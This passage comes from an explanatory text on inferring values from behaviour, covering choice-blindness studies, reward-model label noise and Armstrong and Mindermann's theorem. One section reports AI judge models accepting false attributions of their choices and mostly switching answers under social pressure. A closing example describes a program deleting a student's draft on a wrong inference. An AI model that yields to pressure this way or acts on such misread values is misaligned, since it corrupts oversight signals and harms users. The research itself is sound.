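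Some people explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so that feature cannot have caused the choice. Others named a feature found only in the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so they must have kept some memory of their real choice. Most reasons, such as "a nice face", would have fitted either picture.

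The researchers compared these explanations with ones people gave for choices that nobody had tampered with. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion, and the explanations were about equally long. An observer therefore cannot identify the false reasons by how sure the speaker sounds. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, that people make up most of their ordinary explanations too. Their data do not establish this, because they could identify an invented reason only where they had swapped the picture and so could not count invented reasons in the ordinary trials.

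An explanation given after a swap may still be partly true. A woman holding a photograph she did not choose might say she picked it because she likes the earrings. Her account of the choice is false, but she may really like the earrings. For an observer who wants to know what she values, her taste matters more than how she made the choice.

### Whether people really miss the swap

Participants might notice the swap and keep quiet out of politeness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled this out. But interviews also depend on people's willingness to speak up, so researchers have looked for signs that people cannot easily suppress, such as pupils widening with surprise and mental effort. In 2025 Grassi and colleagues reported pupil measurements and behaviour suggesting that some people register a swap without saying so.

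Johansson and colleagues did not ask after each choice whether the picture was the right one, because they wanted to copy ordinary life, where people don't expect trickery. They had no doubt that most participants would have caught the swaps if their task had been to look for them. So the 13% detection rate applies to relaxed and trusting people, and is weak evidence of what they could notice if they tried.

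The way an interviewer asks also matters. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped people describe in detail how they had chosen before they saw the swapped picture. After these interviews, participants detected 80% of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people can gain access to their decisions with the right guidance. A simpler possible explanation is that someone who has just spent several minutes describing a choice remembers the chosen face better and so notices the swap, even if she is wrong about why she chose it. The interview improved people's knowledge of what they had chosen, but the detection rate does not measure whether they knew their reasons.

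### Moral and political opinions

People can also be led to defend moral opinions they did not express, though they presumably care more about these than about the unfamiliar faces in the photographs. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a paper survey of moral statements, with a patch of glue hidden on the clipboard. When a participant turned the page, some of the statements peeled away and exposed reversed versions, so a mark for prohibiting something became a mark for permitting it. The researchers then asked participants to read the statements aloud and explain their answers. Participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals at the time, well above the rate for faces. When they missed a reversal, many argued for the opposite of what they had just endorsed.

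In a later study of Sweden's 2010 general election, the group changed people's survey answers on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, so that the completed survey put each person in the opposite camp. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the resulting summary of their politics. As many as 48% then said they would consider voting for the other side.

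The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that a quick intuition usually produces a moral judgement, and that people then look for reasons to support it, mainly to persuade others. He drew on interviews about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with contraception and no regrets. Many people called this wrong and warned of birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out both, they dropped those reasons but still said it was wrong.

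Edward Royzman and colleagues challenged this interpretation in 2015. They found that many people did not believe the story's assurance that no harm would follow. Someone who thinks such a relationship is bound to hurt somebody may well be objecting for that reason, even if she can't defend it to an interviewer who insists on the unlikely details. In a 2012 study, Joseph Paxton and colleagues gave people a strong argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. Those who had time to think about it became more tolerant, so reasoning can change a moral judgement as well as justify one already made. In Haidt's model, this can happen but is uncommon, and a few strange stories are not enough to show how common it is in everyday moral life.

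### How an invented reason can become a real one

The swaps that led people to give false explanations also affected their later choices, which makes the problem worse. In a 2014 study, the Lund group showed people the same pairs of faces a second time, and those who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose it this time.

Strandberg and colleagues found a similar effect for politics in 2018. They secretly reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given about political issues. Half the participants only had to confirm their answers, and the other half also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the reversals. When they did not correct a reversal, their attitudes shifted towards the false answer, and the shift was still there a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people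 produced the same results.

Asking people for their reasons can therefore also construct a preference. If an assistant program mistakenly tells the woman that she chose to rest because she dislikes the course, and then asks her to explain, she may end up disliking it more.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that rationalising can be useful, because much behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social custom, which often contain useful information that nobody has put into words. Suppose a driver always slows down before a certain bend because of near misses she no longer remembers. If she asks herself why, she may decide that the bend is dangerous. That belief is not what made her slow down, so her explanation is wrong, but the belief is true and she can now use it to warn a friend or plan another route. On this account, rationalising resembles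 inverse reinforcement learning, with a person observing her own behaviour and inferring beliefs and desires that would make sense of it.

The argument works only if there is a good reason behind the behaviour. Slowing before the bend has one, but favouring the right-hand end of a table seems not to. A shopper who picks an item because of its position and concludes that she likes the weave has formed a false belief about herself. When the chosen item has been swapped for another, the person explains a choice she did not make. Cushman can fairly reply that experimenters set up these cases on purpose, and that people's everyday habits usually exist for a reason. That may be so, but people have no obvious way of telling whether they are rationalising a useful habit or an accident.

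### Choice blindness among people who label AI answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people who compare answers for a reward model would notice if someone swapped their choices. The study, a single-author preprint, had 50 participants recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

Each participant read 20 short conversations from a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic and chose the better of two AI answers for each. After half of the choices, a new page showed only one of the answers, under a heading saying the participant had selected it, and asked for a written reason. In four of these ten cases, the page showed the answer the participant had rejected.

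Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and let the other 182 (91%) pass without comment. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2%, but this is calculated as if the swaps were independent. The 50 participants supplied four swaps each, and all 18 objections came from 11 of them, so the true uncertainty is larger.

In one case, a participant compared two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected explanation, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this explanation as specific and accurate.

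Most of the written reasons were less clear-cut. AI raters sorted them by which answer they referred to, and Wu checked the results by hand. Only 42 of the 200 (21%) drew on the swapped answer, as in the Lucifer case. Another 69 (34.5%) fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen, and 71 (35.5%) were too vague to assign, such as "Good response. I like it". Nine people who had not objected to any swap could still describe the swapping in a questionnaire at the end. With the 11 who had objected, they make up the 40% of participants who showed some awareness of it. So some of the participants who seemed not to notice probably did notice but said nothing. People who are paid by the task have little incentive to stop and complain.

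### Why 91% is not an error rate

Wu made the swap after the participant had chosen, and an ordinary labelling system would have stored the original choice. The study therefore does not show that 91% of the preference labels behind today's chat assistants are wrong. In the Lucifer case, the label would have been good, because the participant picked the better answer before writing a worthless defence of the other one.

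Whether a person notices a swap depends on how well she remembers her choice and how far she trusts the page in front of her, while the accuracy of her label depends on how well she compared the two answers when both were visible. A careful judge with a poor memory could miss every swap and still label every pair correctly. Labels chosen by tossing a coin would be useless, even if the person remembered each result and so caught every swap.

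Wu argues that people who notice a swap and say nothing produce the same corrupted training signal as people who do not notice. This would be true if labelling systems swapped answers, but ordinarily nothing swaps them.

Another figure in the study says more about the labels. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of the pairs, when tossing a coin would give 50%. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that the new and the old labellers each miss it equally often, independently of one another. If e is their rate of error, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

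(1 − e)² + e² = 0.561,

and so e is about 0.32. On these assumptions, each group would get about a third of the pairs wrong. But people can also disagree because they want different things from an answer, and this calculation counts every such difference as an error. A more direct test would show the same person the same pair again a few weeks later, which Wu lists as future work. Even this would measure only consistency, since a person can repeat a mistake.

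The participants were also ordinary online workers, and many professional systems keep both answers in view throughout. The face experiments and their successors make it plausible that labellers miss swaps, but trained labellers who can see both answers could miss them at a quite different rate.

### AI models as judges

Many developers now save money by having AI models instead of people compare the answers. Wu tested 15 such models from eight companies on 200 pairs of answers. Each model first chose an answer and explained its choice. Wu then calmly referred to the other answer as the model's choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4.1% to 33% of the time.

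The comparison with the human participants is unfair because a model's earlier answer was still in the conversation, so the model could in effect look it up. When Wu had the models first give only the letter of their choice, without reasons, acceptance of the false attribution rose significantly in four of the 15. In DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still corrected it almost every time. Wu concludes that some models had been matching the wording of their earlier reasons, while others went back to the two answers.

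In a further test, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and suggested that the model reconsider. About half of the 13 models with usable results switched at least 91.4% of the time. A coding error made the results unusable for the other two. Wu treats this switching as giving in to social pressure, which is a serious fault in a judge that is supposed to be independent. It differs from choice blindness because the model can change its choice even when it has an accurate record of it. The 15 models were mostly small or fast, and none was among the strongest by the autumn of 2026, so newer judges may behave differently.

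### What reversed labels do to a reward model

Wu's last experiments measured how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu took the full training set of 160,800 pairs and reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. Wu then trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion, and tested them on 8,552 other pairs with unaltered labels.

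The average gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer halved once Wu had reversed 16.3% of the labels for the small model and 32.6% for the larger one. Developers usually check instead the percentage of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. This fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who looked only at this percentage would probably not notice that anything was wrong.

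A little algebra shows why the two measures come apart. Suppose that labellers prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that someone then reverses a random fraction s of the labels. The labels will now favour A with probability

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p),

which is the same as

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2s)(p − ½).

Random reversals pull the probability towards one half, but not past it as long as s is below 50%. If A really scores 1 point more than B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives p = 0.73. With 30% of the labels reversed, p′ is 0.59, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.37 points, but A still comes out ahead. The formula predicts that small differences will halve at s = 25%, and Wu's two results lie on either side of that.

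A program that picks the highest-scoring answer needs only the order of the scores, so a halved gap does not mean that half of the information is lost. The order of such a pair would stay the same with unlimited data, but some pairs change order when data is limited. After 10% of the labels had been reversed, the small reward model ordered about 11% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on unaltered labels. After 30% had been reversed, it ordered about 20% of them differently.

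Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had the damaged reward models choose the best, and graded their choices with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as more labels were reversed, and disappeared at 50%. It had to disappear there, because labels that are reversed half the time contain no information about what people prefer. Without that information, the small reward model trained on them ranked answers partly by their length. Even so, the scores that the damaged models gave their chosen answers rose as the number of candidates grew. This is partly arithmetic, since the best of 64 scores will nearly always be higher than the best of two, whatever the scores measure. It is still a useful warning to developers who treat a rising score as a sign of progress.

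Errors in real labels can go unnoticed. Wu mentions UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset in which a scoring bug distorted the ratings. People found the bug only by reading through the data months after its release, and correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

It also mattered which labels were wrong. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest difference in score or those with the smallest. Reversing the pairs with the largest difference had little effect on the reward models, but reversing the closest pairs meant they learned almost nothing. Wu considers errors on close pairs the more realistic danger, because the AI judges were most likely to accept a false attribution when their original preference was weak. It is less certain that people do the same. In the photograph experiment, people missed swaps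 between very different faces just as often as swaps between similar ones, although two faces can look different and still be equally attractive.

Random reversals are the easiest kind of error to correct, because they average out as developers collect more labels from more people. More labels will not remove an error that labellers share, such as preferring confident answers to correct ones.

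## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of watching people is enough by itself to find the errors they share. They suppose that an observer knows a person's complete policy, which is what she would do in every situation. The observer can then predict her perfectly but still cannot tell what she values.

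### Any reward function fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, which turns R into the policy p(R). The pair is compatible with an observed policy π when p(R) = π.

Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner makes R compatible with π. The proof uses a planner p that ignores its reward function and always returns π, so p(R) = π for every R. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. It hardly restricts the planner either, since it rules out only planners that cannot produce π from any reward function.

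A planner that ignores rewards is a strange description of a person, but more ordinary planners cause the same trouble. The woman on the evening course studied on 8 evenings out of 20. If D is the value to her of studying over resting, the Boltzmann formula gives

P(study) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βD)).

Her choices fit D = −0.41 if β = 1, and D = +0.41 if β = −1, which describes someone who tends to take the worse option. The product βD is −0.41 in both cases, so both predict that she studies 40% of the time, and observing more evenings of this kind could not distinguish them.

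Few people would believe that she systematically prefers the worse option, but a more believable planner has the same effect. One way to arrive at −0.41 was to count an evening's progress as +0.5 and the tedium as −0.91. Her evenings look the same whether the −0.91 reflects tedium that matters to her for its own sake or only an urge to rest that she would gladly be rid of. In the first case, resting is better for her on balance. In the second, the −0.91 belongs in the planner, and studying is worth +0.5 to her.

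Using probabilities does not avoid the problem. The chance of seeing policy π from someone with reward function R is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners p. To calculate it, the observer needs P(p), a starting probability for each planner, and behaviour cannot supply this. Armstrong and Mindermann see here an instance of David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

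### Ambiguities of scale and timing

Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some doubt about rewards, but most of that doubt is less serious than being unable to separate values from mistakes. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which policy is best. This ambiguity is harmless because the person's preferences stay in the same order. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that other ambiguities disappear if the observer sees the person act optimally in enough different environments.

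New environments can reduce the ambiguity caused by reward shaping. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from situation s to situation s′, where Φ gives every situation an arbitrary number. Along any path these additions cancel out except at the two ends, so the best policy stays the same. For the woman, shaping could replace part of the reward for finishing the course with small rewards for progress. As long as studying reliably leads to progress, an observer could treat these as rewards for studying and make the same predictions about her evenings. But if the college changed the course so that studying no longer brought her closer to finishing, she would stop studying if she wanted only to finish, but might carry on if she were rewarded for studying itself.

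Mistakes cause a worse ambiguity. How she spends her evenings determines only the product of β and D. Doubling D and halving β keeps the product the same and harmlessly changes the scale, but multiplying both by −1 also keeps it the same and reverses what she appears to want. Observing her in new environments does not help, because a model that reverses both her planner and her rewards still predicts everything she does there.

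### How badly a guess can turn out

A machine that cannot identify someone's values might still look for a cautious course of action that does fairly well whatever they are. To measure how well it does, researchers use regret, the reward that a policy misses out on compared with the best possible policy:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

V(π, R) is the total reward that policy π can expect under R, and V*(R) is the most that any policy can expect. Here π is the machine's policy instead of the person's. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on caution that Armstrong and Mindermann carry over to values. For any policy π,

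max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R),

where the maximum on the left is over all reward functions R, and the one on the right is over all reward functions and all policies π′. In other words, the worst case for even the most cautious policy is at least half as bad as the worst case for any policy.

The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. It uses the R with the largest gap between the best policy's total reward, M, and the worst policy's, m. If the machine's policy earns v under R, its regret is M − v. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −m, the machine earns −v, and its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest possible regret, so at least one of them must be at least half of that.

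Suppose an assistant must either re-enrol the woman or withdraw her. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so a wrong choice has a regret of 2. Tossing a coin has an expected value of 0 whichever choice is right, so its expected regret is 1, which is half the maximum and the lowest any strategy can guarantee.

The bound concerns the worst case over every possible reward function, including absurd ones. If the assistant had good reason to be 99% sure that she wanted the course, re-enrolling her would have an expected regret of only 0.02, but that confidence would have to come from something other than her behaviour. The bound also does not require a large set of possible reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two, each rewarding time spent in a different place. A machine with no information about which one is correct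 can do no better than alternate between the two places, which loses half of the attainable reward.

### Three explanations that are too simple

Several theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. After 20 evenings, nobody can rule out that the woman will study every night from the 21st onwards. But a rule with a sudden change on evening 21 takes longer to state than one without it, so there is reason to bet against it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. An observer who uses this measure typically halves a theory's starting probability for every extra binary digit in its program.

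Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs, which they call degenerate, that are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The explanation "she wants to finish the course but procrastinates" therefore can't be much simpler than these strange alternatives.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about her | What an assistant serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
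| Returns her actual policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She values nothing | Anything at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake | Keep her doing what she already does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is a mistake | Get her to do something else |

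The three degenerate pairs are simple. Each takes at most a few more lines of code than the simplest compatible pair, which is the one with the shortest program. Running that pair's planner on its reward function gives her policy, and the extra lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs.

A similar step reverses the values in any pair of planner p and reward R. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of every reward before using it, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Given −R, this planner reverses the sign again and produces the same policy as p does from R. If (p, R) fits a woman's behaviour, then (−p, −R) must fit it too, and its program is about the same length. An observer who relied only on fit and simplicity could not tell whether she wants to finish her course or wants to fail it but consistently acts against that goal.

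Measuring simplicity differently does not help much. One alternative counts running time as well as length. The planner in the second row looks slow by this measure because it has to work out her policy again for each action it compares, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner able to read the reward function's code can detect this pattern and run the policy only once. Another alternative requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three pairs in the table, but an observer could still divide her situations into two groups and use the first pair for one group and the second pair for the other.

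### What the simplicity argument proves

The first theorem, the regret bound and the fact that the degenerate and reversed pairs fit her behaviour are all proved. The claims about length also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct account of the woman is the single symbol 0 and every other account takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming a "reasonable" one, in which converting one pair to another adds at most a small number of symbols, c. There is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language, but this is a minor weakness, since the conversions take only a few lines in ordinary programming languages.

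The more important gap is that a degenerate pair can be close to the simplest without being the simplest. If turning the simplest pair into a degenerate one takes 30 extra binary digits, an observer who halves the probability for each extra digit will consider the degenerate pair about a billion times less likely. So if the pair that people would consider reasonable were also the simplest, Occam's razor could still distinguish it from the degenerate ones.

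Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable account is considerably more complex than the simplest pair. They argue that it has to specify exactly how large each bias is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle questions people disagree about. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in an experiment on choices between gambles, some people changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for the other. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values without finding one.

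These arguments are suggestive but weak. The biases also show up in behaviour, so any program that reproduces the behaviour has to account for them somehow. Nor does extra information always make a program longer. A program that calculates a planet's orbit from the law of gravity may be much shorter than a list of the planet's past positions, even though only the program can be used to work out where the planet would have gone from a different starting point. Similarly, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain her values and her errors as separate parts. Whether it does depends on how brains produce behaviour, which nobody knows in enough detail.

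The same problem came up in the published conference reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). In the submitted version, the claim about complexity was an assumption inside a theorem. One reviewer called this assumption strong and unjustified and added that the constant c might be large, but found the explanation convincing after reading the reply. The reviewer also thought that the regret result added little to the one by Everitt and colleagues and that the argument about simplicity was the real contribution.

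The reversed pair is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true. "Take the best option" and "take the worst option" are about equally long instructions, and a list of rewards is about as long as the same list with the signs changed. Even if the reasonable account were the simplest of all, its reverse would be almost as short, so simplicity would give little reason to choose between them.

### Whether bad explanations fail in new situations

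The degenerate pairs would still predict the woman's behaviour if the course moved to the mornings, because Armstrong and Mindermann start from her complete policy, which already includes what she would do then. A reward function that gives 1 only for the actions on a list compiled from 20 evenings would be useless in the mornings. But an observer with less data could build the pairs from the best available prediction of her behaviour, and they would then predict her mornings as well as that prediction did.

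The pairs do fail as guides to helping her. A reward of zero for everything gives an assistant nothing to aim for, so an observer could reasonably reject it. This would require a modest assumption about what a useful answer looks like. That assumption would not exclude the reversed pair, which gives an assistant a clear goal in every new situation, but always the opposite of what she wants.

Critics also object that the argument would apply equally to physics, where people still trust Occam's razor. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong replies by imagining invisible angels that push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but physicists lose nothing by ignoring the difference, because both theories make the same predictions. When two accounts of a person's values predict the same behaviour,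 evidence about behaviour can't change their relative probability either, but a machine that acts on the wrong account may do serious harm.

The danger grows when the machine can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a program that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. The advertisements may have given the buyers a new desire, which they then satisfied rationally, or they may have led the buyers to act against values that had not changed. Both explanations predict the same sales, but only the second is a reason for the program to stop showing the advertisements.

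### How people manage it

People often agree when they infer each other's values. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people too, so this agreement must come from shared assumptions that people did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, which are about what counts as a value or as a mistake.

A reader of Armstrong's earlier essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* suggested that one fairly weak assumption, that people get better at choosing with practice, might be enough to start inferring their values. For example, a toddler might choose repeatedly between a cupcake and a cricket. The first time, he puts the cricket in his mouth and cries. By the fiftieth time, he reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. An observer who assumes that he has improved with practice can infer that he prefers the cupcake, and can also start to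 learn what crying and smiling mean.

This assumption would usually exclude the reversed pair, since a person who wanted the opposite of what he chose would get worse with practice. But practice does not always bring people closer to what they value. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that someone who tried heroin would probably then act like someone who wanted it. A machine that treated learned behaviour as better evidence of values could conclude that everyone wants heroin and that people who have never tried it are making a mistake. Most people would reject this conclusion, but they would be relying on a view about addiction as well as on the behaviour.

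### Looking inside the brain

The theorem concerns a person's policy, so data about how she reaches her decisions could in principle add information. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice has to fold or call, and she calls, which means matching his bet so that both show their cards.

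She may have called because she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both explanations lead her to call, so her action does not distinguish them. If an observer could see that she estimates the odds from the cards and calls when her chance of winning is above one half, the money explanation would look much more plausible.

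The observer would still need to know what the parts of her reasoning represent. In a computer program, a variable labelled "chance of winning" might store something else, and brain cells have no labels. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of a brain would help without a function to extract beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

Even knowing every step of an agent's program is sometimes not enough to tell what it values. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press another button until the outsider presses the switch again. The switch could be like brain surgery that overrides what the agent wants, or like a release from tiresome social duties that lets it do what it wants, or it could change what the agent enjoys. The program fits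 all three descriptions equally well.

Some readers objected that this agent is too simple to have values, and one compared it to a retractable pen. Armstrong replied that many human values that people have not examined closely behave much like the agent, because considerations that may or may not be relevant can switch them. He also gave the example of a chess program that goes to great lengths to keep its bishops. Keeping them may be one of its goals, or its goal may be to win and it may overestimate how much bishops help.

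A chess programmer could probably answer that question by finding the part of the program that scores positions and checking what it is for. Brain data might similarly show that the woman's expectation of finishing the course weakens when she is tired, which would rule out some explanations of her behaviour. That would be progress, but someone would still have to decide whether tiredness distorts her judgement or gives her a good reason to rest.

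### Unlimited data and the model of error

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without using Kolmogorov complexity. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open.

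He argues that a machine that imitates an expert copies her mistakes along with her skill. To improve on her, the machine needs a model of error to decide which parts of her behaviour to keep. Developers can't train this model by rewarding accurate predictions, because a model that attributes more of her behaviour to error can predict it as well as one that attributes more of it to values.

Existing models of error mostly add random noise to good choices. Christiano thinks human decisions come instead from a complicated mixture of processes shaped by evolution, and that describing how people fall short of rationality may be as hard as describing their behaviour completely. He expects that any principled answer to what the brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values. He also thinks progress in cognitive science may show that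 this question was badly defined, which is close to Chater's view that people have no hidden layer of values.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people choose fairly well and a simple model of error is roughly right. This helps explain how inverse reinforcement learning could improve routes in Google Maps even though the theorem also applies to drivers. It is reasonable to assume that most drivers want to reach their destination without getting stuck in traffic. Christiano doubts that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have much wider consequences and mistakes are far harder to identify.

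## Learning values and biases together

The Boltzmann model cannot represent someone who errs in the same direction every time. An observer can instead build a particular bias into the planner and estimate its strength together with the person's values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for a kind of impatience that makes people abandon their own plans. It uses "preference" to mean how much a person likes one option compared with another, which is narrower than a value.

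They give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A program that fits a reward function to this person's smoking can predict their behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

### Hyperbolic discounting

Some people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, they change their minds and take the $100. An ordinary discount factor γ can't produce this reversal, because one extra day multiplies a reward by the same γ whether the day is tomorrow or next month. Hyperbolic discounting instead multiplies a reward that is d steps away by

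1 / (1 + kd),

where k measures how impatient the person is. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now. Seen from a month away, the $100 is worth 100/31, or $3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or $3.44, so waiting looks better. Any k above 0.1 gives the same reversal.

The woman on the evening course may be impatient in this way. On the evening itself, the tedium of studying counts as −0.91 and the progress as +0.5, for a total of −0.41. Suppose that the progress pays off 20 evenings later and that k is 1 per evening. Its undiscounted value is then 0.5 × 21, or 10.5. A week earlier, the tedium counts as only −0.91/8, or −0.11, while the progress counts as 10.5/28, or 0.38. She therefore prefers to study when she plans the evening but to rest when it comes. A choice made in advance, such as paying for a place in a study group, could reveal this, but a count of her evenings cannot.

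### Naive and sophisticated planners

An impatient person's behaviour also depends on whether she expects to change her mind. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated agents who walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice is naive, meaning she assumes her later self will weigh things as she does now. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut store and she goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to another branch of the store, nearer her starting point. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her own choices correctly, so she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnuts.

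Suppose that a doughnut is worth 4 and the café 8, that k is 1, and that the doughnut store is 3 steps away and the café 5. At the start, the doughnut's discounted value is 4/4, or 1, and the café's is 8/6, or 1.33, so Alice heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the doughnut store, the doughnut is worth its full 4, while the café, still 2 steps away, is worth only 8/3, or 2.67.

The formula for both agents gives the worth of action a in situation s, imagined from a distance of d steps:

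EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected EU(s′, a′, d + 1).

U is the reward function, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the next action. The agents differ only in how they predict a′. Alice predicts what she would choose if the action were still d + 1 steps away. Beth predicts what she would choose at distance zero, which will be the actual distance when she acts. Each agent then acts with d = 0 and chooses by the Boltzmann rule, which adds some random error.

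### Inferring the value and the bias from one walk

Evans and colleagues describe a possible agent by her beliefs about which restaurants are open, her reward function, her type (naive, sophisticated or not impatient at all), her k and her level of random error. Their program goes through the combinations, calculates how probable each one makes the observed walk, and multiplies this by a starting probability:

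P(agent | walk) ∝ P(walk | agent) × P(agent).

The starting probabilities are uniform within set limits.

Alice's walk shows how the café's value, V, and her impatience, k, constrain each other. Assume the doughnut is still worth 4 and there is no random error. With k = 1, she sets out for the café only if V/6 is more than 1, and gives in at the door only if V/3 is less than 4, so V must lie between 6 and 12. With k = 0.1, V must lie between about 4.6 and 4.8. With k = 0, no value of V fits. Weak impatience explains the walk only if V falls in a narrow range, so it ends up less probable than strong impatience.

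The program can also consider quite different explanations for the same choice. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have chosen that route to avoid doughnuts, or because she wanted noodles and did not know the shop was closed.

In another example, an agent goes to the doughnut store twice and the café once. A tally of her visits suggests that she prefers doughnuts, and so does a model that leaves out this kind of impatience. The full program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because her one visit there looked like a deliberate effort to avoid temptation.

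### The comparison with human judges

Alice and Beth are simulated, so Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. In their first experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent choose the café twice rated possible explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In the second, 71 people who had not seen those earlier choices wrote their own explanations. Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the program's top three. The participants and the program both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation, which fits the walks only within a narrow range of values.

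In the third experiment, 50 people saw the two doughnut visits and the one café visit, and 54% judged that the agent preferred the café. This share of people is not directly comparable to the program's 0.59, which is a degree of confidence. If every judge had been 59% confident, all of them would have chosen the café. The split of 27 to 23 is also compatible with guessing, though it does suggest that many people do more than count visits.

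Agreement with human judges shows that the program's assumptions are much like theirs, but those assumptions may be wrong. In Nisbett and Wilson's job-applicant study, people who agreed closely about what had influenced a rating often made the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard was a priority for later work.

Their method avoids the impossibility theorem by assuming that the person's planner is on a short list the programmers wrote, and that apart from the listed biases she tends to choose what is better for her. She does not have to know about the bias herself. Alice could not report hers, since a naive planner is by definition unaware that she will change her mind. But the programmers must have thought of the bias to list it. A program with this list that watched Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would infer that they liked the right-hand stockings, because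 the list does not include a bias for position on the table.

### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and assuming the wrong one can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who blamed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and a program acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

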